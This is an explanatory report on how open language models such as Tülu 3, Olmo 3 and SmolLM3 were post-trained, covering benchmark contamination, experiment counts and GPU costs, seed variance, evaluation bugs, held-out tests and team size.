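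Nvidia used text overlap and embeddings to shortlist suspicious examples for Nemotron 3.5, and tested its process on artificial contamination. It removed 20,671 post-training examples, about 0.09 per cent of the total. These examples were related to 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6 per cent of the questions in the 30 benchmarks it checked.

Searches that use embeddings take more computing. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight GPUs just to compute the embeddings. That is roughly 384 GPU-hours, twice as many as the final SFT run of the smallest Tülu 3 model took.

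### Contamination from other models

Ai2 could remove benchmark questions from Tülu 3's post-training data, but not from the pretraining data of the Meta base models on which Tülu 3 is built. Meta classed 41 per cent of GSM8K and 98 per cent of AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, as contaminated. It estimated that contamination raised scores by at most 1.3 points on GSM8K and by between 8.5 and 19.9 points on AGIEval. Ai2 used GSM8K as a development benchmark and the English part of AGIEval as a held-out one.

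Tülu 3 and Meta's post-trained Llama 3.1 models start with the same contamination from pretraining. Comparisons between them are therefore more reliable than comparisons with other companies' models, whose pretraining data may contain different benchmark questions.

Contamination can also come from the model that writes the training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that synthetic data may still carry information about test questions after developers have deleted the originals. GPT-4o wrote maths problems for Tülu 3, and Ai2 could not check which benchmarks it had already seen. If GPT-4o had memorised a test problem and rewritten it to suit a beekeeper persona, the new version could easily share no 8-gram with the original, but nobody has measured how often this happened.

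With Olmo 3, Ai2 could also inspect the pretraining data. For the version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, Ettinger and colleagues removed prompts that overlapped with pretraining or midtraining data. They did this because earlier studies had found that rewards unrelated to the correct answer can seem to work as well as real ones when a model has already seen the test questions.

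## How many training runs stand behind one released model?

Repeating the recipe for the smallest Tülu 3 model takes four training runs, one each for SFT, DPO, RLVR and the reward model that RLVR needs. Ai2 trained far more models to choose the data and settings. The Tülu 3 paper lists 53 runs in its tables and describes other experiments that bring the total to roughly 100. Many of these runs differed by less than a point in average score, so chance may have determined some of the choices.

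### Fifty-three runs in the tables

A run here means training one model once, with fixed data and settings. The scores in the table below are averages over Ai2's tests. They can be compared only within a row, because the team used different starting models at different times.

| What Ai2 varied | Runs | Lowest and highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Group of datasets removed from the SFT mix | 4 | 58.0 to 58.9 |
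| Chat template | 5 | 51.6 to 53.0 |
| Random seed for SFT, 8 billion parameters | 5 | 59.8 to 60.1 |
| Random seed for SFT, 70 billion parameters | 3 | 70.0 to 72.6 |
| Preference datasets | 14 | 60.5 to 62.3 |
| LLM judge | 5 | 56.6 to 57.3 |
| Preference-tuning method and its settings | 11 | 46.8 to 57.3 |
| Learning rate for DPO, 70 billion parameters | 6 | 71.1 to 74.4 |
| **Total** | **53** | |

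A chat template is the set of markers and line breaks that separates the user's messages from the model's. The random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Changing the seed should not affect scores on average, so runs that differ only in their seed show how much scores vary by chance.

Two of the 53 runs became part of the release, because Ai2 kept the best SFT model of each size from the seed trials. The four removal runs came after the team had settled the SFT mix, so they helped to explain the mix but were not used to choose it.

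### Reinforcement learning and other experiments

The RLVR experiments add up to 34 runs. Ai2 used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that trains a second network, called the value model, to predict the reward a response will earn. In most experiments, the team repeated training with four or six different strengths of the penalty for diverging from the starting model.

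The team tested four strengths on each of three tasks (grade-school maths, competition maths and instructions with constraints), which took 12 runs. They then compared two ways of starting the value model, with six strengths each, for another 12. Adding the reward model's score to the verifier's reward took six runs, and starting from a weaker SFT model took four.

Four of the 34 runs are probably duplicates, because the grade-school maths trials with the usual value model appear to belong to two of these sets. But the published settings include two lengths for the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. If Ai2 tried both lengths with every penalty, the number of runs would double.

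In the experiments, RLVR could improve performance on each of the three tasks, but it did not always raise the average over all tests. That average usually fell as the model moved further from its starting point. The weaker SFT model eventually earned the same training rewards as the DPO model but generally did worse on test questions, so training rewards alone would not have shown the advantage of running DPO first.

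Other comparisons add at least 20 runs, including five intermediate versions of the SFT mix, two trials with base models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and six runs comparing three preference datasets with regenerated versions. The paper also charts results for different learning rates, amounts of data and numbers of passes over the data, but the text does not always give the number of runs.

Some of that work followed from a software problem. Ai2 noticed that models trained with its own code scored lower than models trained in other setups, and traced most of the gap to the way a widely used library averaged the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Suppose two responses have *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> tokens and total losses of *l*<sub>1</sub> and *l*<sub>2</sub>. Processing them together or one at a time gives different results:

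$$L_{\text{together}}=\frac{l_1+l_2}{n_1+n_2},\qquad L_{\text{separate}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{l_1}{n_1}+\frac{l_2}{n_2}\right)$$

The left-hand formula gives every token equal weight, while the right-hand one gives every response equal weight. If one response has 10 tokens and the other has 990, the right-hand formula counts each token in the short response 99 times as much as each token in the long one. Developers often process responses separately to save memory, so a change meant only to fit the hardware could alter what the model learned.

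Ai2 fixed this by summing the losses instead of averaging them. That changed the size of the training updates, so the team had to search for a new learning rate. It tested several rates and both summed and averaged losses on the older Tülu 2 data, and varied the number of passes through the data. Two passes worked best.

### What the runs cost

The paper gives the number of GPUs and hours for the final runs, which is enough to calculate their cost in GPU-hours.

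| Final run | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 32 GPUs × 6 hours = 192 | 64 × 50 = 3,200 | 17 |
| DPO | 8 × 10 = 80 | 64 × 19 = 1,216 | 15 |
| RLVR | 8 × 65 = 520 | 48 × 60 = 2,880 | 5.5 |
| **Total** | **792** | **7,296** | **9** |

The reward model took another 72 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use for Olmo 3, the three final runs would cost about $1,600 for the smaller model and $14,600 for the larger one. RLVR alone took 11,776 GPU-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model.

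The paper gives no total for the experiments. If every run in the first table had used as many GPU-hours as the final run of its stage and size, the 53 runs would have used about 22,000, nearly three times as many as the final runs for both models. The nine runs with the larger model would account for about three-quarters of that total. This estimate is rough because some trials used much less data and the two PPO runs probably used more GPU-hours.

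This explains why Ai2 did most of its experiments on models with 8 billion parameters. Doing all 53 at 70 billion would have taken about 98,000 GPU-hours on the same assumptions. The team also preferred DPO for testing preference data, since one PPO run takes as much compute as 14 DPO runs. With PPO, each new preference mix would also have needed a new reward model, and a reward model's benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well it works in PPO.

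Testing on a small model saves money only if the results also hold for a large one, and Tülu 3's results held only partly. Ai2 settled on somewhat different preference data for the two sizes. RLVR raised the smaller model's score on grade-school maths by 3.3 points but left the larger model's at 93.5, probably because that score had little room to improve. A learning rate the team initially tried for RLVR on the larger model made it diverge sharply and lowered its average score. The team could do little tuning on the 405-billion-parameter model and mostly followed the practice of using lower learning rates for larger models.

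### Which differences are larger than chance?

The five seeds for the smaller SFT model gave averages of 59.8, 59.8, 59.8, 59.9 and 60.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. If *s* is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

$$s_{\text{difference}}=\sqrt{2}\,s$$

For the smaller model, that is about 0.2 points, so two SFT runs with equally good recipes would be unlikely to differ by more than 0.4 points.

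The three seeds for the larger model gave 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. Their standard deviation is about 1.3, so two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by almost two points. Three runs are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that a one-point gap at this size could easily be luck. The best seed for the smaller model was the worst for the larger one, so a team cannot find a lucky seed on the smaller model and reuse it on the larger one.

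In four separate runs, Ai2 removed WildChat, the safety data, the persona data or the maths data, and the smaller model's average score fell by between 1.2 and 2.1 points. These drops are slightly exaggerated because Ai2 compared each run with the best of five runs with different random seeds. Compared with the average of those five, the drops would be about 0.2 points smaller but still well above the variation between seeds.

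Individual benchmarks are less reliable than the average. On HumanEval, with its 164 problems, the drop of 1.7 points after Ai2 removed the persona data amounts to about three problems. If each problem is a random sample of a model's ability, a score *p* on *n* problems has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 2.7 points for a HumanEval score of 86. Two models taking the same test share any unusually hard or easy problems, so the error in their difference may be smaller. Even so, three problems are weak evidence that the persona data helped with coding. The fall of 19 points on IFEval is far too large to explain in this way.

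If the 14 preference mixes were all equally good and their scores varied as little as those of the SFT seeds, the scores would probably span about 0.4 points. They spanned 1.7, so the best mixes were probably better than the worst. But the top three were within 0.44 points of each other, too close to rank with confidence. The paper gives no seed trials for DPO, and DPO scores may vary more or less than SFT scores.

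When scores were close, Ai2 sometimes chose a lower-scoring option for practical reasons. The training data for the final 8-billion-parameter model matches the second-place mix, which scored 0.28 points below the winner. The team chose that mix partly for its better results on precise instructions. For the chat template, it used the third-place option, 0.2 points behind the best, to avoid complications in later stages.

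The learning-rate trials at 70 billion parameters are the hardest to interpret. With one preference mix, a rate of 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> scored 1.6 points higher than 2 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. With the mix Ai2 finally used, the lower rate scored 3.2 points higher. The best rate may depend on the data, or scores may vary a lot from run to run at this size. Repeating the two final-mix runs with another seed would have taken about 2,400 GPU-hours, and Lambert and colleagues do not mention doing so.

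Changing how a model is tested can affect its score more than changing the training seed. The paper gives two averages for the released 8-billion-parameter SFT model, 60.6 in the main results and 60.1 in the experiments. Ten of the twelve test scores are identical, and only MMLU (65.9 versus 62.1) and BIG-Bench Hard (69.7 versus 67.9) differ, probably because the team ran these two tests with different settings.

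### Keeping the best seed

Ai2 used the seed trials both to measure random variation and to choose which models to release. For the larger model, the best seed scored 0.8 points higher than the default. The two extra runs took about 6,400 GPU-hours, more than the final DPO and RLVR runs combined.

Picking the best of several runs is a reasonable way to get a good model, but it makes the recipe look slightly better than it is. Someone who follows the published recipe with a new seed should expect a score closer to the seeds' average of about 71.5 than to the best run's 72.6. Part of that run's lead may also come from luck on the tests Ai2 used to select it, and that part would not carry over to other tasks.

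The team also tried model soups, which average the weights of several trained models. A soup needs no further training, so it takes little compute once the separate runs exist. The best soups scored 60.2 for the smaller model and 72.5 for the larger one, compared with 60.1 and 72.6 for the best single runs, which Ai2 kept.

### How noise affected the design of Olmo 3

Before running experiments for the Olmo 3 base model, Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 tried to make the measurements less noisy. Many decisions about the base model depended on models with no more than a billion parameters. Models that small often do no better than guessing on maths, code and multiple-choice questions, and a benchmark cannot show which of two datasets is better if the models trained on them are both guessing.

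The team grouped benchmarks that tend to rank models in the same order, using 23,000 scores from 70 existing models, and compared averages for each group. It also used more questions from noisy benchmarks and dropped some benchmarks altogether. For the smallest models, it replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a measure called bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB}=-\frac{\log_2 p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})}{\text{number of bytes in the answer}}$$

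Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, and a lower value of the measure is better. If better data raises *p* from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model will still almost always get the question wrong, but the measure will fall by half. The team could therefore see progress long before ordinary scores improved.

This reduces the number of large runs a team needs, but people still had to choose the groups and decide which benchmarks were too noisy. After a clustering program sorted the benchmarks, the researchers moved some between groups by hand.

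### One method, six attempts

There are reasons besides random seeds to doubt a comparison. Lambert and colleagues tested four preference-tuning methods on the same data, starting from an early SFT model with an average score of 55.7.

| Method | Runs | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8, 52.9 |
| Standard DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5, 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8, 53.4, 55.2, 55.7, 56.1, 57.3 |

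SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not need the frozen copy of the starting model. Only length-normalised DPO, the method in the final recipe, beat the starting model, and only in two of its six runs. One combination of settings for this method scored 53.4 with three passes over the data and 57.3 with a single pass and everything else unchanged. If the team had tried only the version with three passes, it would have had good reason to prefer standard DPO.

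The comparison is uneven because length-normalised DPO had six runs and standard DPO had one. It shows that Ai2 found settings that worked for its chosen method, but not that the other methods would have failed with as much tuning. Testing each method six times would have taken 13 more runs.

A count of runs is weak evidence of how thorough a search was, because settings can interact and the number of combinations grows quickly. Three learning rates, three values of β and two options for the number of passes already make 18 combinations for each method.

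### Methods that Ai2 tried and dropped

Lambert and colleagues briefly describe methods that did not make it into the recipe, including online DPO. In ordinary DPO, the pairs of responses exist before training starts, so the model gets no feedback on what it writes as it changes. In online DPO, the current model writes two responses to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the model trains on the new pair.

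Ai2 used a reward model as the judge because it was easier to run at scale than an LLM judge. The team trained the reward model on about 82,000 preference pairs from a public dataset, then on its own maths preference data. For the training on maths problems, the team used 200,000 episodes and tried several temperatures and penalties. Scores barely changed on grade-school maths and fell on competition maths.

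The team did not investigate much further, so the result is weak evidence against online DPO in general. The reward model may have judged maths poorly, in which case a verifier, as in RLVR, might have worked better.

Ai2 tried rejection sampling but dropped it because the gains were small. Its version used the selected responses for SFT and the rest to build preference pairs, then repeated the process with the new model, so each round needed at least one SFT run and one DPO run. If those two runs used as much compute as the final ones, a round would take 272 GPU-hours for the smaller model, not counting the compute for generating and judging the responses.

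Some failures concerned data. Ai2 had made preference pairs from its persona prompts for maths, code and precise instructions. Only the pairs for precise instructions helped. The maths and code pairs did not improve their target scores and slightly lowered the average. SFT data from the same kinds of prompts had helped with maths, so the team could not assume that prompts useful in one stage would be useful in the next.

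Publishing these results can save other teams from repeating the runs, but only if they include enough detail. The account of online DPO gives the amount of data and the number of episodes but no scores, so another team could not tell whether the method had failed by a fraction of a point or by several.

### Deciding which version to keep

A single run can produce many candidate models. For the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, Ai2 planned 400,000 responses in batches of 640, or about 625 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and tested the model every 40 steps. A full run would give about 15 checkpoints to choose from. The team kept an earlier checkpoint for each of the two smaller model sizes because the last one was not the best.

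Ai2 chose the released 8-billion-parameter model from a fairly large set of candidates. Some RLVR runs reached 89.4 on grade-school maths and 84.8 on IFEval, compared with 87.6 and 82.4 for the released model, but Ai2 rejected them because they tended to do worse on other tests. The final search also covered two different DPO models as starting points and several stronger penalties.

The more versions a team compares, the more likely the winner was partly lucky on the tests used to choose it. Ai2 chose the 8-billion-parameter version by its results on competition maths and IFEval, so the published gains on those two tests are probably a little too high. The gain on grade-school maths is more convincing because Ai2 did not use that test to choose the version.

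The team stopped RLVR on the largest model after 75 steps because of compute limits, although it had planned to continue and the maths score was still rising. The first 25 steps had raised that score by more than five points.

### How SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 limited the search

Hugging Face's *Playbook* gives a rule for experiments: "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." The engineers explain that intuition is unreliable. For instance, earlier research found that adding many scientific papers, which look like excellent training data, can make small models worse.

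Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no choices would take 1,024 runs, so the engineers recommend testing one promising change at a time, keeping it if it helps, and testing the next change against the improved version. That takes about ten runs. A team with compute left can then remove each change from the final version to see whether it still matters, much as Ai2 did with its four removal runs.

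This approach can miss changes that only work together, or keep one that later becomes useless. The engineers acknowledge that components interact but say no team has the time or compute to test everything. They advise running only experiments that would help with the model's intended use or improve training.

Small experiments also did not predict every problem. Hugging Face's engineers found that promising results sometimes did not carry over to the full model, and they restarted the main SmolLM3 run after a trillion tokens, about 9 per cent of the 11 trillion used to train the finished model. This was a pretraining run, and mistakes in pretraining waste far more compute than mistakes in post-training.

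Ai2 developed the recipe for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model on smaller models, which kept the search short, but it still had to repeat some experiments. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, is too undeveloped to predict the best settings for a new base model. For SFT, they trained four versions with different learning rates at the same time, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Together, these runs took 36,864 GPU-hours, about five times as many as all the final runs of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model.

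The team then spent about 12 hours testing the results, merging models and confirming which version to use. Testing takes a larger share of the compute for reasoning models because they write long answers. For DPO, the team again compared learning rates, using 64 GPUs for each run. The comparison took about 18 hours of computing, spread over several days because the cluster was unstable. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one lost to technical problems.

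Ai2 released this model in November 2025 and then resumed its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The extension made additional passes over the same training prompts and took 112,896 GPU-hours, three times as many as the four SFT runs. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $226,000. In its announcement of the resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, Ai2 reports gains of at least 4 points on IFEval and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), 5 on AIME (competition maths) and 20 on IFBench (precise instructions).

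A gain of 20 points is much larger than any seed effect in the Tülu 3 trials, but Ai2 does not report repeated runs for Olmo 3.1, which makes the smaller gains harder to judge. The extension shows that training for the first release ended well before reinforcement learning stopped improving the model. The team got a much better model by continuing the run it had already chosen for another three weeks, without new data or another search for settings.

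## What did people find only by building new tests and reading outputs?

Ai2 chose between training runs by comparing benchmark scores, but some faults don't show up in a score. People at Ai2 and Hugging Face found several of them by reading model outputs and building new tests. One new test showed that Tülu 3's largest gain from persona data was almost entirely limited to the benchmark that had inspired the data.

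### Correct answers that scored zero

The test prompt for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, includes four worked examples that show the model how to present its final answer. During development, Ai2's researchers noticed that models often ignored this format. A program that looked for the answer only in the expected place would then mark correct solutions wrong.

Lambert and colleagues therefore wrote an extractor that looks for the answer in three places: the closing sentence used in the worked examples, the last box, and the text between the last two dollar signs, which enclose formulas in LaTeX. Switching to this extractor sometimes raised a model's score by up to 10 points. DPO raised the smallest Tülu 3 model's MATH score by about the same amount, from 31.5 to 42.0.

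The extractor also affected training, because the RLVR verifier for MATH problems uses the same rules.

The wording of the test prompt can matter even more. Ai2 compared two prompts for DeepMind Mathematics, a set of problems in 56 categories. With worked examples in the style used for base models, a Llama 3.1 model trained on the older Tülu 2 data scored 21.7 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored 21.2. With a prompt that explained the task and the answer format, the Llama model fell to 13.6 and Qwen rose to 54.7. Using only the worked examples would have made the two models look equally good at maths. Ai2 refined the second prompt and the rules for extracting answers by reading older models' outputs.

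Flexible extraction can also make mistakes. In Ai2's held-out multiple-choice tests, the program first looks for the exact phrase requested in the prompt, then for looser versions of it. If it finds neither, it takes the last letter in parentheses or, failing that, the last capital letter that stands alone. A response that ends by explaining why option B is wrong could therefore count as an answer of B.

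### Bugs that the benchmarks missed

The loss-averaging bug in Ai2's SFT code gave short responses too much influence. It was easy to overlook because training still ran and the models still improved. A similar problem occurs when several GPUs each average the loss over their own part of a batch, so the number of GPUs can affect what the model learns.

Hugging Face's engineers had a similar experience while training SmolLM3 further on reasoning data. The loss changed dramatically when they had the software split the work between GPUs differently. They later traced this to a library that stored the model's weights and gradients with too little numerical precision.

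The SmolLM3 engineers found another bug by chatting with the model. An early version had reasonable benchmark scores but ignored requests in the system message to play a character, such as a pirate. A processing script had deleted the system message from every training example.

The script had left an empty value in the field for custom instructions, so the chat template inserted its default text. In one example, a user asks for help with an iPhone and the assistant replies as a vampire. The original system message had instructed it to be a "vampire technologist", but the training example contained only the default message, which described a helpful assistant named SmolLM. Because the instructions that explained these characters were missing from the training data, the model tended to switch character at random mid-conversation.

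The two datasets built around system messages supplied about 64 per cent of the examples in the full mix, but fixing the bug did not change the benchmark scores. IFEval, the team's main test of instruction following, puts its constraints in the user's message, so a model can do well on it while ignoring system messages.

The engineers had also found a problem with an earlier SmolLM model by chatting with it informally. They had trained it on WebInstruct, a dataset that looked excellent but focused heavily on science. When they asked the model "How are you?", it replied with equations. They then created a dataset of everyday conversations, and about 2,260 of these went into the first SmolLM3 mix.

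### From a suspicion to a test

A few conversations can reveal a fault, but they can't show how common it is or whether a fix has worked, so the SmolLM3 team sometimes had to build a test. Users can write "/think" to make SmolLM3 reason at length or "/no_think" to get a direct answer. The engineers knew from an earlier project that a model trained on single exchanges may not reason properly in longer conversations.

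Hugging Face built a test of whether its SmolLM3 model would write out its reasoning when asked to. It adapted the idea from Alibaba's Qwen3 team, which had inserted commands for switching reasoning at random points in conversations. Hugging Face took its prompts from Multi-IF, a test of instructions over several turns, and used a program to check whether the model had written any reasoning. An early version of SmolLM3 failed badly at switching its reasoning on after the first turn.

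To fix this, the engineers took single instructions from Tülu 3's persona data and had a Qwen3 model extend them into three-turn conversations with new constraints and written-out reasoning. Adding these conversations to the training data greatly improved the results. The team's standard benchmarks didn't measure this skill, so without the new test they would have had to judge the fix by chatting with the model.

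### Fifty-two new constraints

Ai2 checked its own decisions for Tülu 3 with held-out benchmarks. Most of them already existed, but the team built two new ones for instruction following.

One new test is IFEval-OOD, where OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. It has 52 constraints that go beyond the 25 in IFEval, and a program can check all 52. A group of researchers suggested some of them, and Lambert and colleagues wrote the others. One constraint asks for an emoji at the end of every sentence, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

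For one of the six categories, people wrote complete prompts for particular skills, such as generating a table in CSV format. For the other five, the team combined each constraint with ten WildChat requests that it had not used in training.

People then checked whether each combination of request and constraint made sense. For example, a request to paraphrase a single sentence doesn't fit with a requirement to mention at least 23 different people. When fewer than five prompts remained for a constraint, the team matched it with more requests by hand.

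### How reliable is an automatic judge?

The other new test, HREF, covers 11 kinds of task, including brainstorming, summarising and checking facts. Professional writers of training data supplied the prompts and a reference answer for each. A model's score is the share of its answers that beat those of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

To decide how to pick the winners, Ai2 compared automatic procedures with human judgements of answers from 16 models. Llama 3.1 70B judges nine kinds of task, seven of them with the human reference, and a program judges two other kinds. Providing the reference did not help with brainstorming or summarising, perhaps because good answers to such prompts can differ widely.

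The combined procedure agreed with people 69.4 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (67 per cent). The comparison probably overstates how reliable the judge is, because Ai2 calculated the 69.4 per cent on the same judgements it had used to choose the procedures. Ai2 also compared the procedures with the majority view of four people, which varies less than one person's opinion.

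Because people disagree so often, a small difference in HREF scores is weak evidence of which model most users would prefer. IFEval-OOD avoids this problem by using programs to check whether answers meet the constraints, but it doesn't measure any other aspect of their quality.

### Did the gains carry over to held-out tests?

Once the recipe was complete, Lambert and colleagues ran the held-out tests on the models from their data-removal experiments. The table compares pairs of tests for the same skill. The averages cover five skills, with one test for each.

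| Data removed from SFT | IFEval | IFEval-OOD (held-out) | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics (held-out) | Development average | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 | 64.1 | 29.9 |
| Persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 59.8 | 29.4 |
| Maths data | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 27.4 |
| WildChat | 70.1 | 20.8 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 62.8 | 28.8 |
| Safety data | 71.0 | 17.6 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 63.7 | 29.7 |

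Removing the persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19.2 points but left the IFEval-OOD score almost unchanged. This means that during SFT the persona instructions taught the model to satisfy the 25 types of constraint in IFEval, with no measurable benefit for other types. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of data overfitted to IFEval, improving the benchmark score more than the underlying skill.

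The gain from the maths data did carry over to DeepMind Mathematics, a test not used in development. Without the data, the score fell by 8 points on MATH and by 9 on DeepMind Mathematics. The development tests alone would have shown that both datasets greatly improved their target skills, but not that only one of the improvements was general.

Lambert and colleagues point out that the full mix had the best average on both sets of tests, and conclude that their choices generalise on average. But on the held-out tests, it was only 0.2 points ahead of the version without safety data and 0.5 ahead of the version without persona data. Given how much scores varied between random seeds, these margins are too small to show that either dataset helped there.

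The evidence for the later training stages is stronger. Between SFT and the final model, the held-out average rose from 29.9 to 32.4 for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 41.0 to 44.4 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained less on the matching development tests, where it rose from 78.1 to 80.7.

The smaller model's score on IFEval-OOD rose from 17.6 to 23.9 after DPO, so preference tuning seems to have taught some instruction following beyond IFEval, perhaps partly because the DPO data included about 10,800 WildChat requests in which users set their own constraints. RLVR, which rewarded the model for satisfying IFEval's types of constraint, raised the score only to 24.3.

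The final model scored 82.4 on IFEval, 58 points higher than on IFEval-OOD. The researchers found large gaps in Meta's models as well, and suspect that models with high IFEval scores have generally overfitted to its constraints. The gap alone is weak evidence for this, because some of the new constraints are plainly harder, such as starting successive words with A, B, C and so on, which few people could do in a sensible paragraph. The removal experiment is more convincing because it compares models on the same test.

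### What the averages concealed

Between SFT and the final version, maths scores rose much less on the held-out test, DeepMind Mathematics, than on MATH. The larger model gained 0.1 points on DeepMind Mathematics and 9.3 on MATH, and the smaller model gained 3.1 and 12.2.

The researchers read the responses and found a likely cause. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, and the models had started using it for DeepMind Mathematics too, where it isn't needed. This often interfered with their reasoning, and it also caused the extractor to miss answers. The missing gain was therefore partly a real weakness and partly a measurement error, but the paper does not say how much each contributed.

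Lambert and colleagues write that DPO and RLVR still improved performance on the harder held-out tests. On BigCodeBench, a coding test, this was true of the larger model, whose score rose from 12.2 to 21.6, but not of the smaller one, whose score fell from 11.5 to 7.4. The test has 148 problems, so the smaller model went from solving 17 to solving 11, a drop that could be chance.

Ai2 had no held-out safety test. The smaller model's safety average fell after SFT, and over half of the net drop came from Do-Anything-Now, the set of prompts for getting around safety training. The model's score on it fell from 88.3 to 62.0, while its score on a test that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous rose slightly. A held-out test could have shown whether the model had become more vulnerable in general to prompts like those in Do-Anything-Now.

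### Llama 3.1 on the held-out tests

The held-out tests also change the comparison with Meta's post-trained models.

| Model | Average, development tests | Average, held-out tests | IFEval-OOD | HREF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 65.1 | 34.2 | 24.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.9 | 36.4 | 26.1 | 38.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 76.2 | 47.2 | 27.8 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 74.1 | 51.3 | 34.5 | 45.6 |

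Tülu 3 leads Meta's Llama 3.1 on the development tests at both sizes but trails it on six of the seven held-out tests. The exception is GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

Lambert and colleagues consider the results broadly comparable and conclude that Tülu 3 generalises well. They note that Meta may have used some of these benchmarks during its own development, which would mean those benchmarks were held out only for Tülu 3. This is a fair objection for the five older tests, but Llama 3.1 did better on both IFEval-OOD and HREF, which Meta could not have used because Ai2 created them for the Tülu 3 project.

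The HREF result may favour Meta's models, because the judge is Llama 3.1 70B and may score answers in its own style higher. That bias can't affect IFEval-OOD, where the larger Llama model led by 6.7 points. Tülu 3 therefore seems to lead overall on the development tests partly because Ai2 worked towards those tests. The recipe still came close to Meta's results on most of the other tests.

### Instruction following after Tülu 3

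Besides training Olmo 3 on new types of constraint, Ettinger and colleagues report results on IFBench, a newer test of precise instructions, alongside IFEval.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 93.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 86.5 | 37.3 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | 85.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 85.5 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.4 | 31.3 |
| K2-V2 Instruct 70B | 85.3 | 57.7 |

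Five of these models are within 1.2 points of each other on IFEval but differ by as much as 26 points on IFBench. IFEval alone would have given almost no information about which of them follows other instructions better.

Olmo 3.1 Think scores almost twice as high as OLMo 2 on IFBench, but only 8 points higher on IFEval. This suggests Ai2 made progress on the weakness IFEval-OOD exposed, although the two models also have different base models and differ in whether they reason before answering. If the team used IFBench scores to choose data or settings, some of the gain could again be specific to the test.

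Hugging Face included a similar check for maths when it developed SmolLM3. It used GSMPlus, which contains 10,000 altered versions of grade-school problems from GSM8K, to see whether a model could still solve them.

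## How many people and how much time did the recipes take, and does reuse reduce the work?

Tülu 3 took 10 to 15 people about four months. Nathan Lambert, one of its leaders, thinks two to four engineers could now apply the same methods. Ai2's Olmo 3 reused much of Tülu 3 but had nearly three times as many authors as it did, partly because Olmo 3 also covered pretraining.

### Four months of work on Tülu 3

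The Tulu 3 paper lists 23 authors and marks seven as core contributors. Lambert, its first author, said in a podcast interview recorded just before the release (The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*) that 10 to 15 people were active most of the time. He counted four to seven leads who each did enough to be the first author of an ordinary academic paper.

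Tülu 3 was the post-training team's focus for about 18 weeks, from mid-July 2024 until its release on 21 November, according to Lambert's post *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* in his newsletter, Interconnects. Lambert thinks a team that did this work year-round would have needed about a month less, because starting up and managing a release both take time.

If 10 to 15 people had worked full-time for four months, the total would be 40 to 60 person-months, or three to five years of work for one person. This rough estimate may be too high because some contributors were students or had other projects, or too low because it leaves out authors who helped only occasionally.

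Lambert told The Cognitive Revolution how the team divided the work. At first, two people tried to make rejection sampling work, others compared variants of DPO, and others searched for public datasets. Once the team knew where its model lagged behind Llama, more people moved to building data for particular skills. Towards the end, one person produced the preference data, another trained the model on it with DPO, and another group then did the reinforcement learning. Lambert chose the final SFT mix.

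The team settled the SFT mix about a month before the release, but then retrained the model after removing more benchmark questions and again after finding that the settings for the larger model were wrong. It had already given up on long documents and multi-turn conversations because it had no satisfactory tests for them.

Lambert believes preparing data took most of the working hours, because people mostly wait while the GPUs are training. He considers a shortage of GPUs the biggest obstacle, followed by the difficulty of finding people willing to keep grinding through data experiments. These are one leader's impressions and don't come from timesheets.

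### What the projects cost

The project used between 100 and 600 GPUs at a time, according to Interconnects. At $2 per GPU-hour, 18 weeks of that use would cost between $0.6 million and $3.6 million. The final runs of the two smaller models cost about $16,000 at the same rate, so most of the money therefore went to finding the recipe. Lambert says the team tested about 1,000 checkpoints, most of them from hundreds of experimental runs, so the roughly 100 runs traceable in the paper are only part of the search.

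Lambert guessed that the team had spent more than $50,000 on LLM judges, and that human judgements would have cost millions. At an assumed $15,000 per person-month, staff would add $600,000 to $900,000. Staff may have cost about as much as the GPUs, or only a fraction as much, depending on how many GPUs were usually running.

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model cost $2.75 million, based on the price of 1,024 GPUs for the 56 days that training took. They used elapsed time rather than GPU-hours because it includes crashes, tests and restarts.

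The nine days of post-training come to about $440,000 at that rate, although some steps used only part of the cluster. The total excludes wages, the earlier research, and the later extension that produced Olmo 3.1.

### Why a list of authors is a poor measure

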